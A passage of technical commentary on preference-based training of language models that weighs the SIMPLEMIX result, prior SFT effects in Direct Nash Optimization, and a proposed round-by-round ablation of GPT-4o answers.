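The SIMPLEMIX result is the most direct challenge, because the experiment changed the source of the responses while keeping the labelling method and the number of pairs constant. Tülu started with about a third of Llama's win rate, yet outside pairs gave it no special advantage. But a low win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doesn't necessarily mean that a model rarely writes good answers. Several samples from Tülu may have included one at least as good as the better of the two outside responses. To find out, Li and Khashabi would need to compare the rewards of the two sources on each prompt.

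Prior training complicates comparisons between models. The Tülu checkpoint had received only SFT, while Meta had already trained Llama Instruct on preferences, so a difference between them could come from that earlier preference training instead of how often they succeed. Extra SFT has no consistent effect. In the Direct Nash Optimization experiments, running SFT first made little difference to Llama's final length-controlled win rate but lowered Mistral's from 18.4% to 12.6%, probably because the SFT data came from older models.

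Removing GPT-4o's answers from only one round of the same experiments could be a better test. If the proposal is right, removing them from the first round should do more harm than removing them from the third, when Llama's answers already scored higher. Pairs carried over from earlier rounds would also have to exclude GPT-4o's answers, or the third round would still include them.
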